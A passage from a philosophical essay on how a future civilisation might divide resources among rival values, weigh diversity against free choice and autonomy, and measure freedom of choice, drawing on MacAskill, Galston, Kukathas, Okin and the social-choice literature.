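None of this shows that we should usually commit now. The people making an early commitment may be selfish too, and if they are sufficiently worse than their successors, waiting is better even if nobody learns anything. But the objection does show that, besides keeping futures possible, an optimiser has to care about who will choose between them and put some effort into preventing the worst outcomes in advance, as the post recommends.

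### Dividing the future among rival values

A civilisation that can't agree on what is best could divide its resources instead of waiting. In an interview, MacAskill imagines giving ten billion people equal parts of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade.

How much this achieves depends on how quickly each view's returns diminish. Suppose the supporters of a modest view want a beautiful and peaceful home for a limited number of people, and the future scores x/(x + 0.01) on their view when they control a share x of all resources. The score is 0.99 if they control everything and 0.91 if they control a tenth, which is about 92 per cent of the maximum. Supporters of the total view want as much welfare as possible, so we can suppose that the score on their view is proportional to their share.

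| Share for the modest view | Modest view, per cent of its maximum | Total view with the rest, per cent of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 99 |
| 10% | 92 | 90 |
| 50% | 99 | 50 |

If the two groups tossed a coin for all the resources, each could expect only half of its maximum. Splitting the resources ten to ninety would give both groups far more.

Splitting resources does not in itself benefit two groups whose views are both linear in resources. If one wants as much bliss as possible and the other as much knowledge, an even split gives each half of its maximum, which is also the expected value of a 50% chance of getting everything. The split protects both from ending up with nothing, but that protection doesn't matter to a group that ranks gambles by expected value.

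The same is true of a single person who is unsure what to value. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only bliss matters and a 40 per cent chance that only knowledge does, and treats the two as equally important if true. Devoting everything to bliss has an expected score of 60, compared with 50 for an even split, so her uncertainty gives her no reason to diversify. If she is instead 90 per cent confident in the total view and 10 per cent confident in the modest one, hedging is worthwhile, but she should give the modest view only about 2 per cent of the resources, which is enough to secure roughly 71 per cent of the value possible on that view.

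Nadia's calculation relies on treating the views as equally important, and there may be no neutral way to do that. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider putting different views on one scale by assuming that they agree on how much better the best achievable future is than extinction. They object that this would make the weight of views with no upper limit on value depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which made the best achievable future vastly better on those views. Anyone using this scale would then have had to give them less than a billionth of their former weight in decisions about benefits of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give these views more influence, but they don't press the point, because those methods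 can disagree about which gambles to take.

### Why a free and rich future might fall short

The same essay describes a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. War has ended and nature has recovered. This is close to the best version of the open future, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could miss most of the value humanity could achieve.

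They measure the value of futures by comparing them with gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best achievable one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction would be better than the lesser future for certain. They accept that it isn't obvious that a common-sense utopia falls below this line.

One reason it might is that a single mistake could greatly reduce the future's value, even if the inhabitants are content. The population might be far too small, and people who never exist can't object. Digital workers might have moral claims that their owners ignore, or happy people might lack whatever makes a life good. Nozick's filter would not remove such mistakes, because it eliminates only the communities that people want to leave.

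Moorhouse and MacAskill show how such mistakes might combine by treating the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one in a thousand exceeds about 0.48.

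Much of this pessimism comes from multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, a typical future would score 0.5, and one failure would lower the score by at most a fifth of the maximum. Multiplying makes sense if the goods are worthless without each other, but happiness seems to keep some value in a uniform society. The pessimism also depends on assuming that the factors are independent. If good institutions raised all five together, so that they were always equal, the average product would be about 0.17, more than five times as high. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors the average future would achieve almost none of the possible value, which could make work on improving the future astronomically more important than work on survival. A reader may take this as a reason to distrust the model.

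Their other argument concerns scale. If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would also have to use resources efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best arrangement of matter probably produces far more value per unit of resources than almost any other, so nearly all resources would have to go into repeating it. The later Forethought article is more cautious and recommends agnosticism about whether the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than other likely uses. But a much smaller gap would be enough for most futures to miss half of the possible value.

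A defender of the common-sense utopia can refuse gambles on a near-best future by holding that value has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia comes close to it. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people will think this discredits the linear view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that such views also have serious problems. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity changes the total so little that the view is almost linear in practice. If it applies only to what humanity adds, we have to decide how to count bad things. If we subtract them from the good things before applying the limit, a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of joy would become a mostly great future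 once we added a single happy solar system. If we apply separate limits to the good and the bad, one star system's worth of bad things could spoil a civilisation that spans every star within reach. These are serious problems, but so is giving up a hundred billion wonderful lives for one chance in a hundred thousand of something better, and it is not clear which is worse.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a low fraction of the best achievable value would be barren. The joy and freedom in a common-sense utopia would be entirely real, even if something vastly better were possible. Another participant asks why we should aim at a narrow target that we will probably miss, when we could steadily improve the society we have. A viatopia partly answers this, because most of what MacAskill wants from it would be an improvement even if no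 one reached a near-best future.

### Why agreement may not last

People with very different ideals agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but they may not agree about the future, because much of this agreement is about means, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues. A hedonist and someone who thinks welfare is getting what you want will both build a hospital, because illness interferes with pleasure and with most plans. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they have to decide what to use their health and wealth for. The hedonist may want minds in undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires to satisfy, and the other may see little value in them.

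The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, and some of their agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

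One reply is that some of these goods are also valuable in themselves. If Raz is right that being the author of one's life is part of living well, people will still want autonomy when they have everything else, so agreement about its value could survive abundance. Better information should also bring people closer to agreement, since many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes. And if there are moral truths that good reasoning tends to find, people who start with different moral views may come to agree.

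Forethought accepts that superintelligent advisers could correct many errors, but doubts that this would be enough. If there are moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing ensures that people with different starting points will reach the same view. Even two committed hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. This last argument is persuasive only if small differences matter enormously, because people who want a common-sense utopia can live together in one without agreeing on the best possible experience.

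### What trade could recover

People who never agree may still be able to bargain. In a *moral trade*, which Ord analysed in a 2015 article, people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, he can start recycling in return for her no longer dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved.

Trade on a cosmic scale could achieve much more. Supporters of a common-sense utopia might take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to supporters of the total view, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups may also be able to trade because they value different places or want their resources at different times. A minority that cares about digital minds could give the majority resources in exchange for treating those minds well, if the majority would have to give up little to do so.

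Even two groups with linear views can both gain from compromise if they find a *hybrid good*, something that scores well on both views. Suppose one group values bliss and the other wisdom, and a single kind of mind can produce 80 per cent as much of each as a mind designed for that value alone. Filling the future with such minds gives each group 80 per cent of its maximum, instead of the 50 per cent it would get from an even split. But that future might contain only one kind of life, so a successful compromise between values doesn't have to produce variety.

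Forethought doubts that linear views will often have good hybrids, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. Groups whose views look similar may have the least to offer each other. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to trade, but either could make a deal with environmentalists who want to leave some galaxies untouched.

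The most serious objection is that people who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources, which leaves him worse off whether or not he pays. If people carried out even a small fraction of such threats, the suffering could cancel out much of the gain from trade, especially on views that give suffering extra weight. Trade also needs several parties with some power. A dictator has little reason to bargain, and a majority can ban whatever a minority values most.

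MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The possibility of convergence and trade has raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best, so someone who thinks a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible should be much more optimistic.

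### When the uncertainty is gone

Option value comes from uncertainty and disappears with it. If the government already knows that the wild valley will be worth 36, it gains nothing by deciding later, and the formula gives 36 − 36 = 0. Now suppose that after ten thousand years of reflection, people establish beyond doubt that Chidi's life is the best use of resources, and everyone with any power accepts the result. An optimiser who valued variety only as a hedge would then see every world devoted to another way of life as a waste. If exits mattered only because they helped people discover better worlds, there would no longer be any reason to keep them open.

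That day may never come, because new circumstances raise new questions and a civilisation that feels certain may be wrong. An optimiser could therefore have good reason to preserve many ways of life for a very long time. MacAskill suggests in one of the interviews that the long reflection might fail to settle some fundamental questions, and that people might then devote part of civilisation to art and flourishing and part to pure bliss.

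A bargain could also outlast the uncertainty if people still wanted different things. But it would protect the boatbuilders' world only as long as somebody with bargaining power wanted it to exist. Anyone who thinks the boatbuilders should be able to carry on regardless needs a different argument, either that variety is good in itself or that the boatbuilders have a right to keep their way of life.

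## When free choice and diversity conflict

Suppose nobody interferes with the boatbuilders, but their children prefer to compose music. A right to keep up the old way of life won't save it, because nobody wants to use that right. People who value variety for its own sake will regret the closing of the last boatyard, but people who value free choice need not.

Writers who defend freedom usually expect diversity to come with it. Livermore considers the possibility that diversity is a sign of a good society rather than valuable for its own sake, since people with broad scope to determine their own lives tend to live in different ways. But free people may all want the same thing, and a society may be diverse because some of its communities don't let their members change.

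### Eight people and one best life

In his replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all arrive at the same best life. Each has chosen sensibly, but if they value variety, they may all prefer that different groups live very differently. MacAskill therefore suggests that variety could be a *moral public good*. A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, so everyone is tempted to leave the effort to others.

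Suppose there are eight people. The best life is worth 10 to the person who lives it, and any other life is worth 9. Each person also values every additional kind of life in existence at 0.3, whoever lives it. They all start with the best life.

| People who switch, each to a different life | Value to each person who switched | Value to each person who kept the best life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
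| 1 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 12.1 |

Someone who switches alone loses 0.7, so nobody does. Yet if seven people switch, all eight are better off than in the uniform society they started with. This arrangement won't last by itself, because each of the seven could gain 0.7 by going back to the best life while the other six kept their new lives.

They can fix this without a ruler. Each could sign a pledge to take up a different life if all the others sign, and they could draw lots for who keeps the best one. Refusing to sign then means staying at 10 and giving up at least 1.1. If the winner of the draw pays each of the others 0.125, everyone ends up with about 11.2. To deal with the temptation to go back, they could each agree to leave a deposit worth more than 0.7 and forfeit it if they return to the best life, which they would still be free to do.

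Pledges are harder to arrange among millions of people. If everybody has to sign, one person can block the deal. If fewer signatures are enough, people may hold back and hope that others sign. A smaller group can go ahead if its members gain more from its own variety than they give up by signing. Here four people would be enough, but if each extra kind of life were worth only 0.001 to each person, the group would need more than a thousand members who all lived differently. The members' descendants also will not have signed the pledge.

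A society could instead subsidise unusual lives, as with the free ships in Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In the eight-person case, a payment of 0.8 to everyone who takes up a new kind of life would make switching worthwhile even if no one else did. Seven such payments would cost 0.7 per head. But if one of the eight has no interest in variety and keeps the best life, a compulsory levy would take that person from 10 to 9.3 and give them nothing they want. Voluntary contributions would avoid this, but people would again be tempted to let others pay.

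The problem arises because each of the eight tries to raise their own score. Someone who cared equally about everyone would switch even if nobody else did, since this lowers their own score by 0.7 and raises the others' scores by a total of 2.1. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that even people who each do the most good they can may together produce a worse outcome. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, reply that this conflicts with the standard view of goodness, on which the value of an outcome depends only on what it contains. The Saturation View fits the standard view, so people who all used the Saturation View to rank futures would mainly have to work out who takes up which life.

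All of this depends on the 0.3. If the eight people don't care about variety, the uniform society is what they want, and diversifying it makes seven of them worse off. MacAskill's suggestion is therefore a reason to help people get the variety they want, but not to impose it on people who don't want it. Those who think variety is good in itself would have to persuade them or accept the result.

### Autonomy or diversity

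Political philosophers have discussed a related conflict in liberal states with traditional minorities. William Galston distinguishes two possible purposes of liberalism. If its purpose is *autonomy*, the state should help everyone examine and revise the way of life they grew up with. If its purpose is *diversity*, the state should let individuals and groups live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning, even if that understanding leaves no room for questioning it. *After Autonomy*, a review of Galston's book *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), describes diversity as the older purpose, which autonomy replaced only during the Enlightenment.

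Free choice and diversity can conflict in schooling. If a state requires every school to train children to question their parents' beliefs, the children have more choice, but communities built on obedience may not survive. If the state leaves those communities alone, it has more kinds of community, but fewer children can choose between them.

Galston sides with diversity. At a Washington panel, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he argued that the principles of a liberal state needn't govern every association inside it. The Catholic Church may exclude women from the priesthood, for example, although the law rightly forbids ordinary employers to discriminate that way. He bases this partly on Berlin's view that values conflict. Stephen Macedo, a political theorist at Princeton, replied that nearly everyone in such disputes already accepts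 that parents, children and the state all have legitimate claims, and that Berlin's pluralism doesn't determine how to weigh them. Macedo thinks a general presumption in favour of diversity puts "a heavy finger on one side of the scale", and that a pluralist ought to decide case by case.

This seems right as a criticism of the derivation, and it echoes Crowder's objection to the argument from pluralism to liberty.

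Galston does set limits. A community may not imprison its members, and they must have an effective right to leave, not merely a formal one. But Green, in a review of *Liberal Pluralism*, objects that Galston also lets some people lead other people's lives for them. An appeal to living by one's own convictions can justify dropping out of school, but not taking someone else out of it. This objection is especially awkward for a future of many worlds, because after the founding generation most people in a world will not have chosen to live there.

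### A sea with many islands

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas tolerates much more than Galston does. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a sea of mutual toleration, with communities as its islands. The state may not reform these communities, however illiberal they are, but no community may force anyone to stay. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him calling this freedom to leave the individual's "only fundamental right".

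Kukathas doubts that a good life has to be an examined one. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) describes his example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan. The fisherman knows little of the wider world and can hardly evaluate his beliefs, but he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. He may have more interest in protecting his outlook from challenge than in questioning it. Kukathas considers it a serious wrong to force people to act against their conscience, whether or not they arrived at their convictions by reflection.

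The example of the fisherman gives us good reason to think that a life without much reflection can go well. It is less helpful for deciding what to do about his daughter, who may dislike the life that suits him.

Kukathas opposes special privileges for minority cultures partly because a group's leaders may have different interests from its ordinary members. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, answers that this is just as good a reason not to leave groups alone. Girls who learn from birth that they are inferior may go along with their treatment because they have little power or don't feel entitled to anything better. Kukathas would annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed to the state, but a family has many ways to prevent her from appealing. In practice, Okin says, he would allow parents to coerce a daughter if they can get away with it.

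She also describes Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel where boys, according to the scholars she is criticising, learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. A boy with no gift for religious study is legally free to leave but is unprepared to do anything else.

How well a right to leave protects someone depends on what she would lose by leaving and what she believes about life elsewhere. Suppose a woman would have a welfare of 7 elsewhere, but losing her family, income and standing would lower it by 5. She will stay as long as her welfare in the community is above 2. If her teachers have convinced her that life outside is worth only 4 before those losses, she will stay even at 0. The community's leaders can therefore treat her worse the more she would lose by leaving, or the less she learns about the alternatives, and they have some control over both.

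Fagan argues that some burdens of leaving don't fit into a sum like this. He draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindu women in the Netherlands, some of whom had abusive husbands. They had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else. But they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that a woman gains full adult status through marriage, and their parents would often have been ashamed to take them back. Fagan says that for some of them, leaving would have meant becoming a different person, and he asks what kind of life they could have left for.

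Kukathas answers both critics by holding that people are free if they can act on their preferences, wherever those preferences came from. This keeps officials from declaring that contented people are really oppressed. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh gives a reason to take that danger seriously. According to Parekh, several Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. French feminists who saw only subordination missed this. But Kukathas's answer is too broad, because it also implies that a community which raises girls to want no other life has not limited their freedom at all. We can respect an adult's decision to stay and still object to an upbringing that kept her from learning that she could leave.

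### What real exit requires

Norton, who shares much of Kukathas's tolerance, thinks a society as a whole counts as liberal only if leaving a group is a real option. In a modern Western country, he says, this means at least that everyone receives an education and can support themselves outside the group. He would also let the state remove children whose parents deny them minimal care. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, likewise argue that a right not to be stopped at the border is not enough if people lack the capabilities needed to leave.

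Alexander's archipelago has the most detailed arrangements for leaving. Anyone may go to an embassy of the common government and get a free ticket out, and the government will use force against a community that threatens the person's family. Children in an abusive community may not know they can escape, so every child must attend a class, taught by an outsider, about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital admits everyone, so people can leave without first finding a community that will take them.

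These rules would answer many of Okin's worries, but they also make some ways of life impossible. Alexander lets each community decide how much contact it has with outside ideas, except for the class. A community that can last only if its children never hear about the alternatives will lose those children, and supporters of autonomy will think it deserved to. Galston could accept the loss as necessary for effective exit, while Kukathas could object that the government is now imposing its own ideal of an examined life on people like the fisherman.

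A ticket or a class can't give a person a new sense of who they are, which was Fagan's concern, but variety may help. A woman whose only alternative to a strict religious world is a secular city must give up almost everything to leave. If she could also choose a world with the same festivals, food and prayers but more equal marriages, she could escape her husband without ceasing to belong. Many small differences between worlds may help her more than a few enormous ones, even though a world similar to existing ones would add little diversity on a measure like Weitzman's.

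### Worlds that multiply

Nozick expected his framework to weed out communities that people want to leave. But a community can grow without attracting anybody. The Hutterites, a Christian group who live communally, increased in number although many members left, because the average woman had nine children, according to 1985 research that Bostrom (2009) cites. If half the children in such a community leave, each couple still has 4.5 who stay, on average, and the community more than doubles in a generation. If couples have only two children, a community just keeps its size even when nobody leaves.

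If two communities have equal birth rates, the one that keeps more of its children will grow faster. It may keep them because it is a good place to live, or because it tells them nothing about anywhere else. Weak rules on exit therefore leave some people trapped and also give the communities that trap them an advantage over the rest.

Small differences in growth rates lead to huge differences in population if they continue. Suppose that one world in a thousand doubles its population every 50 years, as do the new worlds it founds, while the other 999 double every 100 years. After about 1,000 years, the fast-growing kind has as many people as all the others combined. After 2,000 years, it has more than 99.9 per cent of the total population. This would happen much faster with digital inhabitants, who could copy themselves in moments.

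Nobody has to suffer in the process while there is still room, since the slower worlds are growing too. Once the room runs out, the outcome depends on the rules. If each world keeps what it holds, all thousand kinds survive, most of them as tiny minorities. If the fast-growing worlds can seize or buy up the others' resources, most kinds may disappear. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, fears a worse outcome, in which unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organisation while eliminating every form of being we care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help intelligent life to multiply.

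Protecting each world's territory restricts only theft and conquest, which most defenders of free choice already oppose. A rule that reserves an equal share of unsettled space for each existing kind of world goes further, because it stops people from peacefully settling places nobody else is using. A limit on births or copying would restrict some of people's most personal choices. It would also have to apply everywhere, since a single world that escaped the limit could eventually outnumber the rest. Enforcing it would therefore take an authority with great and lasting power.

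Whether such rules sacrifice choice depends partly on whose choices we consider. If one kind of world takes over, people born later will have nowhere different to go, so someone who wants as much capacity for choice as possible, now and later, may support a limit on expansion. But a person who honours free choice may refuse to stop a peaceful family from settling an empty moon, whatever the long-run result.

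### Why languages disappear

Languages are an imperfect measure of how much variety people lose as societies come into contact. *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists roughly 7,000 in use and classes more than 40 per cent as endangered. Livermore cites a much bleaker 1992 estimate by the linguist Michael Krauss that 90 per cent would be extinct or severely endangered within a century.

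We can't tell from these figures why people stopped speaking a language. Some were forced to. Canada's residential schools took Indigenous children from their families and punished many of them for using their own languages. Poverty can have a similar effect without any ban, as when parents speak only the national language at home because employers won't hire anyone who speaks it badly. In other cases, people marry into another community or prefer its language. To judge whether a loss was freely chosen, we would have to know whether the speakers would have made the same decision if their own language had brought no penalty at school or work.

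In a 2022 study of 6,511 languages, Lindell Bromham and colleagues found that contact with other languages does not in itself drive language loss. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent more years in school. But roads and schools give people new options as well as putting pressure on old ways of life, so the correlations fit free choice and compulsion equally well.

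Even when every family chooses to give up a language, they might have kept it if they had decided together. A language is useful only if other people speak it, so each family that gives it up makes it less useful to those who remain. Like the eight people with the best life, the families may all make a sensible decision and still all regret the result.

Choice and diversity often don't conflict. Children can grow up speaking two languages, and a state that pays for teaching in both gives them more options while keeping the smaller language alive. Ending forced assimilation also helps both choice and diversity. The two conflict only when people have the means to continue a way of life but choose not to.

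In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that societies can become more alike while variety *within* each of them grows. Two isolated valleys may have different languages and songs but offer each inhabitant only one way to live. After a road connects them, the valleys may become much more alike while the people in each have dozens of occupations, religions and kinds of music to choose from. Whether this counts as a loss of variety depends on whether we compare the valleys with each other or compare the lives of the people in them.

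### When only one can survive

Suppose a world of 3,000 people has a language, a religion and a craft found nowhere else. This way of life survives because the children learn nothing about other worlds. If they were taught honestly about the alternatives, most would leave as adults, and the way of life would end within two generations. The common government has already tried subsidies and bilingual schools, without effect.

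Those who put autonomy first have to open the class and accept that something irreplaceable will disappear. Kukathas would leave the community alone, and so has to accept that some children will stay in lives they would have rejected if they had known more. Supporters of the total view will ask how happy the people are and what else the resources could produce. To them, the language and the children's ignorance matter only through their effect on welfare.

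People who value variety for its own sake have a reason to keep the class closed. They may still think the children's claims outweigh that reason, or that a civilisation with vast resources can create variety elsewhere, among people who will want the lives they get. But if they give variety enough weight to prefer the closed world, they are using the children to maintain a pattern the children might not care about.

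Someone who mainly wants to keep options open might record the language, film the craft and store the religious texts before the class begins. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries of use mainly in prayer and scholarship, so a record can sometimes be enough to revive a practice. Such records keep the way of life available to anyone who later wants it, without requiring any child to live it in the meantime.

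## Whether choice can be measured and maximised

Teaching the children of that closed world about the alternatives would give each of them a wider choice but end its way of life. People who accept this exchange seem to think that one outcome contains more choice than the other, and that more is better. If choice is also the chief good, it is hard to see why we shouldn't produce as much of it as possible. Those who turned to choice to avoid optimisation would then be optimising choice instead of welfare.

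One response is to deny that choice comes in amounts that we could maximise. Economists have studied most closely whether it does. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguished freedom's instrumental role from its intrinsic value. If freedom is only a means, we can measure whatever it is a means to, but if it is good in itself, we need a way to tell how much of it a person has.

### Counting options

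An *option set* is a list of the alternatives open to someone, who will pick exactly one. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for comparing how much freedom such sets offer. The first is that all one-option sets offer equal freedom, because a person with a single option has no choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

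Together, these harmless-sounding conditions allow only one ranking, in which sets with more options offer more freedom and sets with the same number offer equal freedom. Suppose the options are to farm, fish, teach or weave. Being able only to farm offers as much freedom as being able only to teach. Adding fishing to both keeps them equal, so farming-or-fishing is equal to teaching-or-fishing. Being able only to fish is also equal to being able only to weave, and adding teaching to both makes teaching-or-fishing equal to teaching-or-weaving. So farming-or-fishing is equal to teaching-or-weaving, and by the same steps any two pairs are equal. Similar reasoning shows that any three options offer more freedom than any two.

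Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule naive. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, because the rule is so crude that at least one of the axioms behind it must be rejected.

If we measure freedom by counting options, a person who must choose among three awful fates has the same freedom as one who can choose among three excellent careers. Sen blamed this result on the axiom about single options. He thought it absurd to say that someone whose only option is to hop home from the office on one leg is as free as someone whose only option is to walk.

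A defender of counting can answer that Sen's objection concerns the value of freedom rather than its amount. Van Hees thinks preferences affect only the value, and Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues the same about the quality of our options. A choice among three awful fates would then be real but nearly worthless. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to maximise choice, since they should now maximise the value of freedom, which counting doesn't measure.

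Similar options cause a separate problem, which Pattanaik and Xu illustrate with an example. Under their axioms, being able to travel only by train offers as much choice as being able to travel only in a blue car. If we add a red car to both, the axiom about new options implies that a train and a red car offer as much choice as a blue car and a red car. Almost everyone would say that the person with the train has more choice. This matters in a future of many worlds because an authority could multiply its citizens' measured freedom by founding a thousand worlds that differ only in trivial details, such as the colour of the buses.

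### Weights and possible preferences

A simple fix is to give options different weights and add up the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, suggests low weights for options that are unacceptable from the standpoint of human rights. She also shows that if we know only that the weights are positive, we can rank two option sets only when one contains everything in the other. We could then say that a government that closes some worlds and opens none reduces choice, but we couldn't judge one that replaces ten worlds with eight others. Fixed weights don't solve the problem of the cars either, because the red car adds the same amount whatever else is available.

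We could instead value a set of options by its best option, as economists usually do, but this gives no value to the options a person doesn't choose. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates this with Jill, who most wants to be a civil engineer. On this measure, her options are worth the same whether engineering is the only career open to her or she chooses it from a wide range of good careers.

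They could have value if Jill isn't sure what she will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who would rather have two options open than either one alone. He showed that, if their rankings of option sets meet certain consistency conditions, we can describe them *as if* they were uncertain about their future tastes. In a simple version, the value of a set A is

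V(A) = Σ p(s) × (the value of the best option in A, given taste s),

where p(s) is the probability of ending up with taste s and the sum runs over all the tastes a person might have. A second option adds value if it would be the best one under at least one of those tastes. A duplicate adds nothing, so the blue car is worthless to someone who already has the red one and will never care about colour.

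The "as if" matters because someone's behaviour alone can't tell us whether she is uncertain about her future tastes or values freedom itself. Someone certain to stay in her village may still like being free to leave, and we can represent her ranking by inventing a taste for city life that she will never have. If people value flexibility because they are uncertain, it has the same kind of option value as an undammed valley, and an optimiser who maximised Kreps's formula would be maximising expected welfare.

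Foster's own proposal doesn't use probabilities. One set offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if, under every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. *Notes on Effective Freedom* points out that this can rank sets even when the possible preferences are opposed. Suppose a woman will come to want either as much company as possible or as little as possible. A choice between a hermitage and a city gives her more effective freedom than a choice between a village and a town, because one of the extremes will suit her better whichever preference she develops. But if she might also come to like villages best, neither pair is better under all three preferences, so the proposal can't rank them.

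Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that, when measuring freedom, we consider the preferences a reasonable person might have in someone's position. This leads to two plausible rules. Freedom increases if we add an option that some reasonable person would like best, and it stays the same if we add an option that no reasonable person would choose. By these rules, adding a walk to a set that contains only a flogging increases freedom, while adding a flogging to a set that contains only a walk changes nothing. Both additions produce the same set, so being able only to walk offers more freedom than being able only to be flogged. We therefore have to give up either these rules or the idea that all one-option sets offer equal freedom.

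Sugden later questioned the rule about adding good options. A person torn between three careers may have to think hard about what matters to her. If we offer her a fourth that is plainly better, she is better off but has much less to think about. Mill valued choosing partly because it exercises our judgement, but a measure that goes up when we add excellent options can go up even when choosing takes less judgement.

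### Measuring how different the options are

We could deal with the cars by giving an option more weight the less it resembles the others. Klemisch-Ahlert measures the range that the options cover, so an option lying between two existing ones adds nothing. Van Hees objects that, on this measure, a law permitting only the opinions at the two ends of a left-right scale would give people as much freedom of speech as a law that also permitted everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this result, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions.

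Van Hees tries a more gradual approach, in which a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the existing options. He shows that this easily leads to contradictions. An example can use holidays that differ only in length, where a holiday's distance from a set is the difference in length between it and the nearest holiday in the set.

We start with two sets that offer equal freedom, one containing only a one-week holiday and the other only a four-week holiday. If we add a three-week holiday to both, it differs by two weeks from the one-week holiday but by only one week from the four-week holiday, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. Next we add a two-week holiday to both. It differs by one week from its nearest neighbour in either set, so {1, 2, 3} still offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday before the three-week one, the same reasoning implies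 that {2, 3, 4} offers more freedom than {1, 2, 3}.

Using the distance to the furthest member also leads to a contradiction. Other measures of difference avoid it. Weitzman's sum of gaps, for example, gives both sets of three holidays the same score. It can do so because it drops the rule behind the contradiction, which says that the higher-scoring set must still score higher after a new option, equally far from both sets, is added to each. So we can measure how different options are, but not in a way that meets every condition we might expect.

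The rankings also conflict. Suppose Dana now prefers a quiet life by the sea but has an even chance of coming to prefer a busy one. She might have any of four option sets. The values and distances are invented.

| Dana's options | Number of options | Best option by her present taste | Average of the best option under each taste | Diversity (sum of gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One superb fishing village | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
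| Five similar fishing villages | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| One fishing village and one city | 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Three very different labour camps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Each measure ranks a different set first. Counting favours the five villages, her present taste favours the superb one, Kreps's formula favours the village and the city, and diversity favours the labour camps. Some combination of quality and difference would presumably do better than any of these alone, but somebody has to decide how to weigh a better option against a more unusual one, and MacAskill has to make the same sort of judgement about his map.

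### Counting possible futures

Some people want to maximise choice on a much larger scale. Supporters of an "effective utopia", an idea from online discussions of AI, would give the greatest number of freedoms to the greatest number of people, and they measure a person's freedoms by how many futures that person could bring about. They also want people to be able to undo their decisions, and imagine a simulated map of possible histories that anyone could enter, explore and leave.

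Making mistakes reversible is a sensible aim, and it fits well with the idea that people should be able to revise their choices. Measuring choice by counting possible futures is much less convincing. Someone who can make 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible futures, or slightly more than a million. Giving her the right to leave her world doubles that number, but so does letting her choose between two colours of curtain. To say that leaving matters more, we have to judge which differences between futures are important, and we can't do that by counting them.

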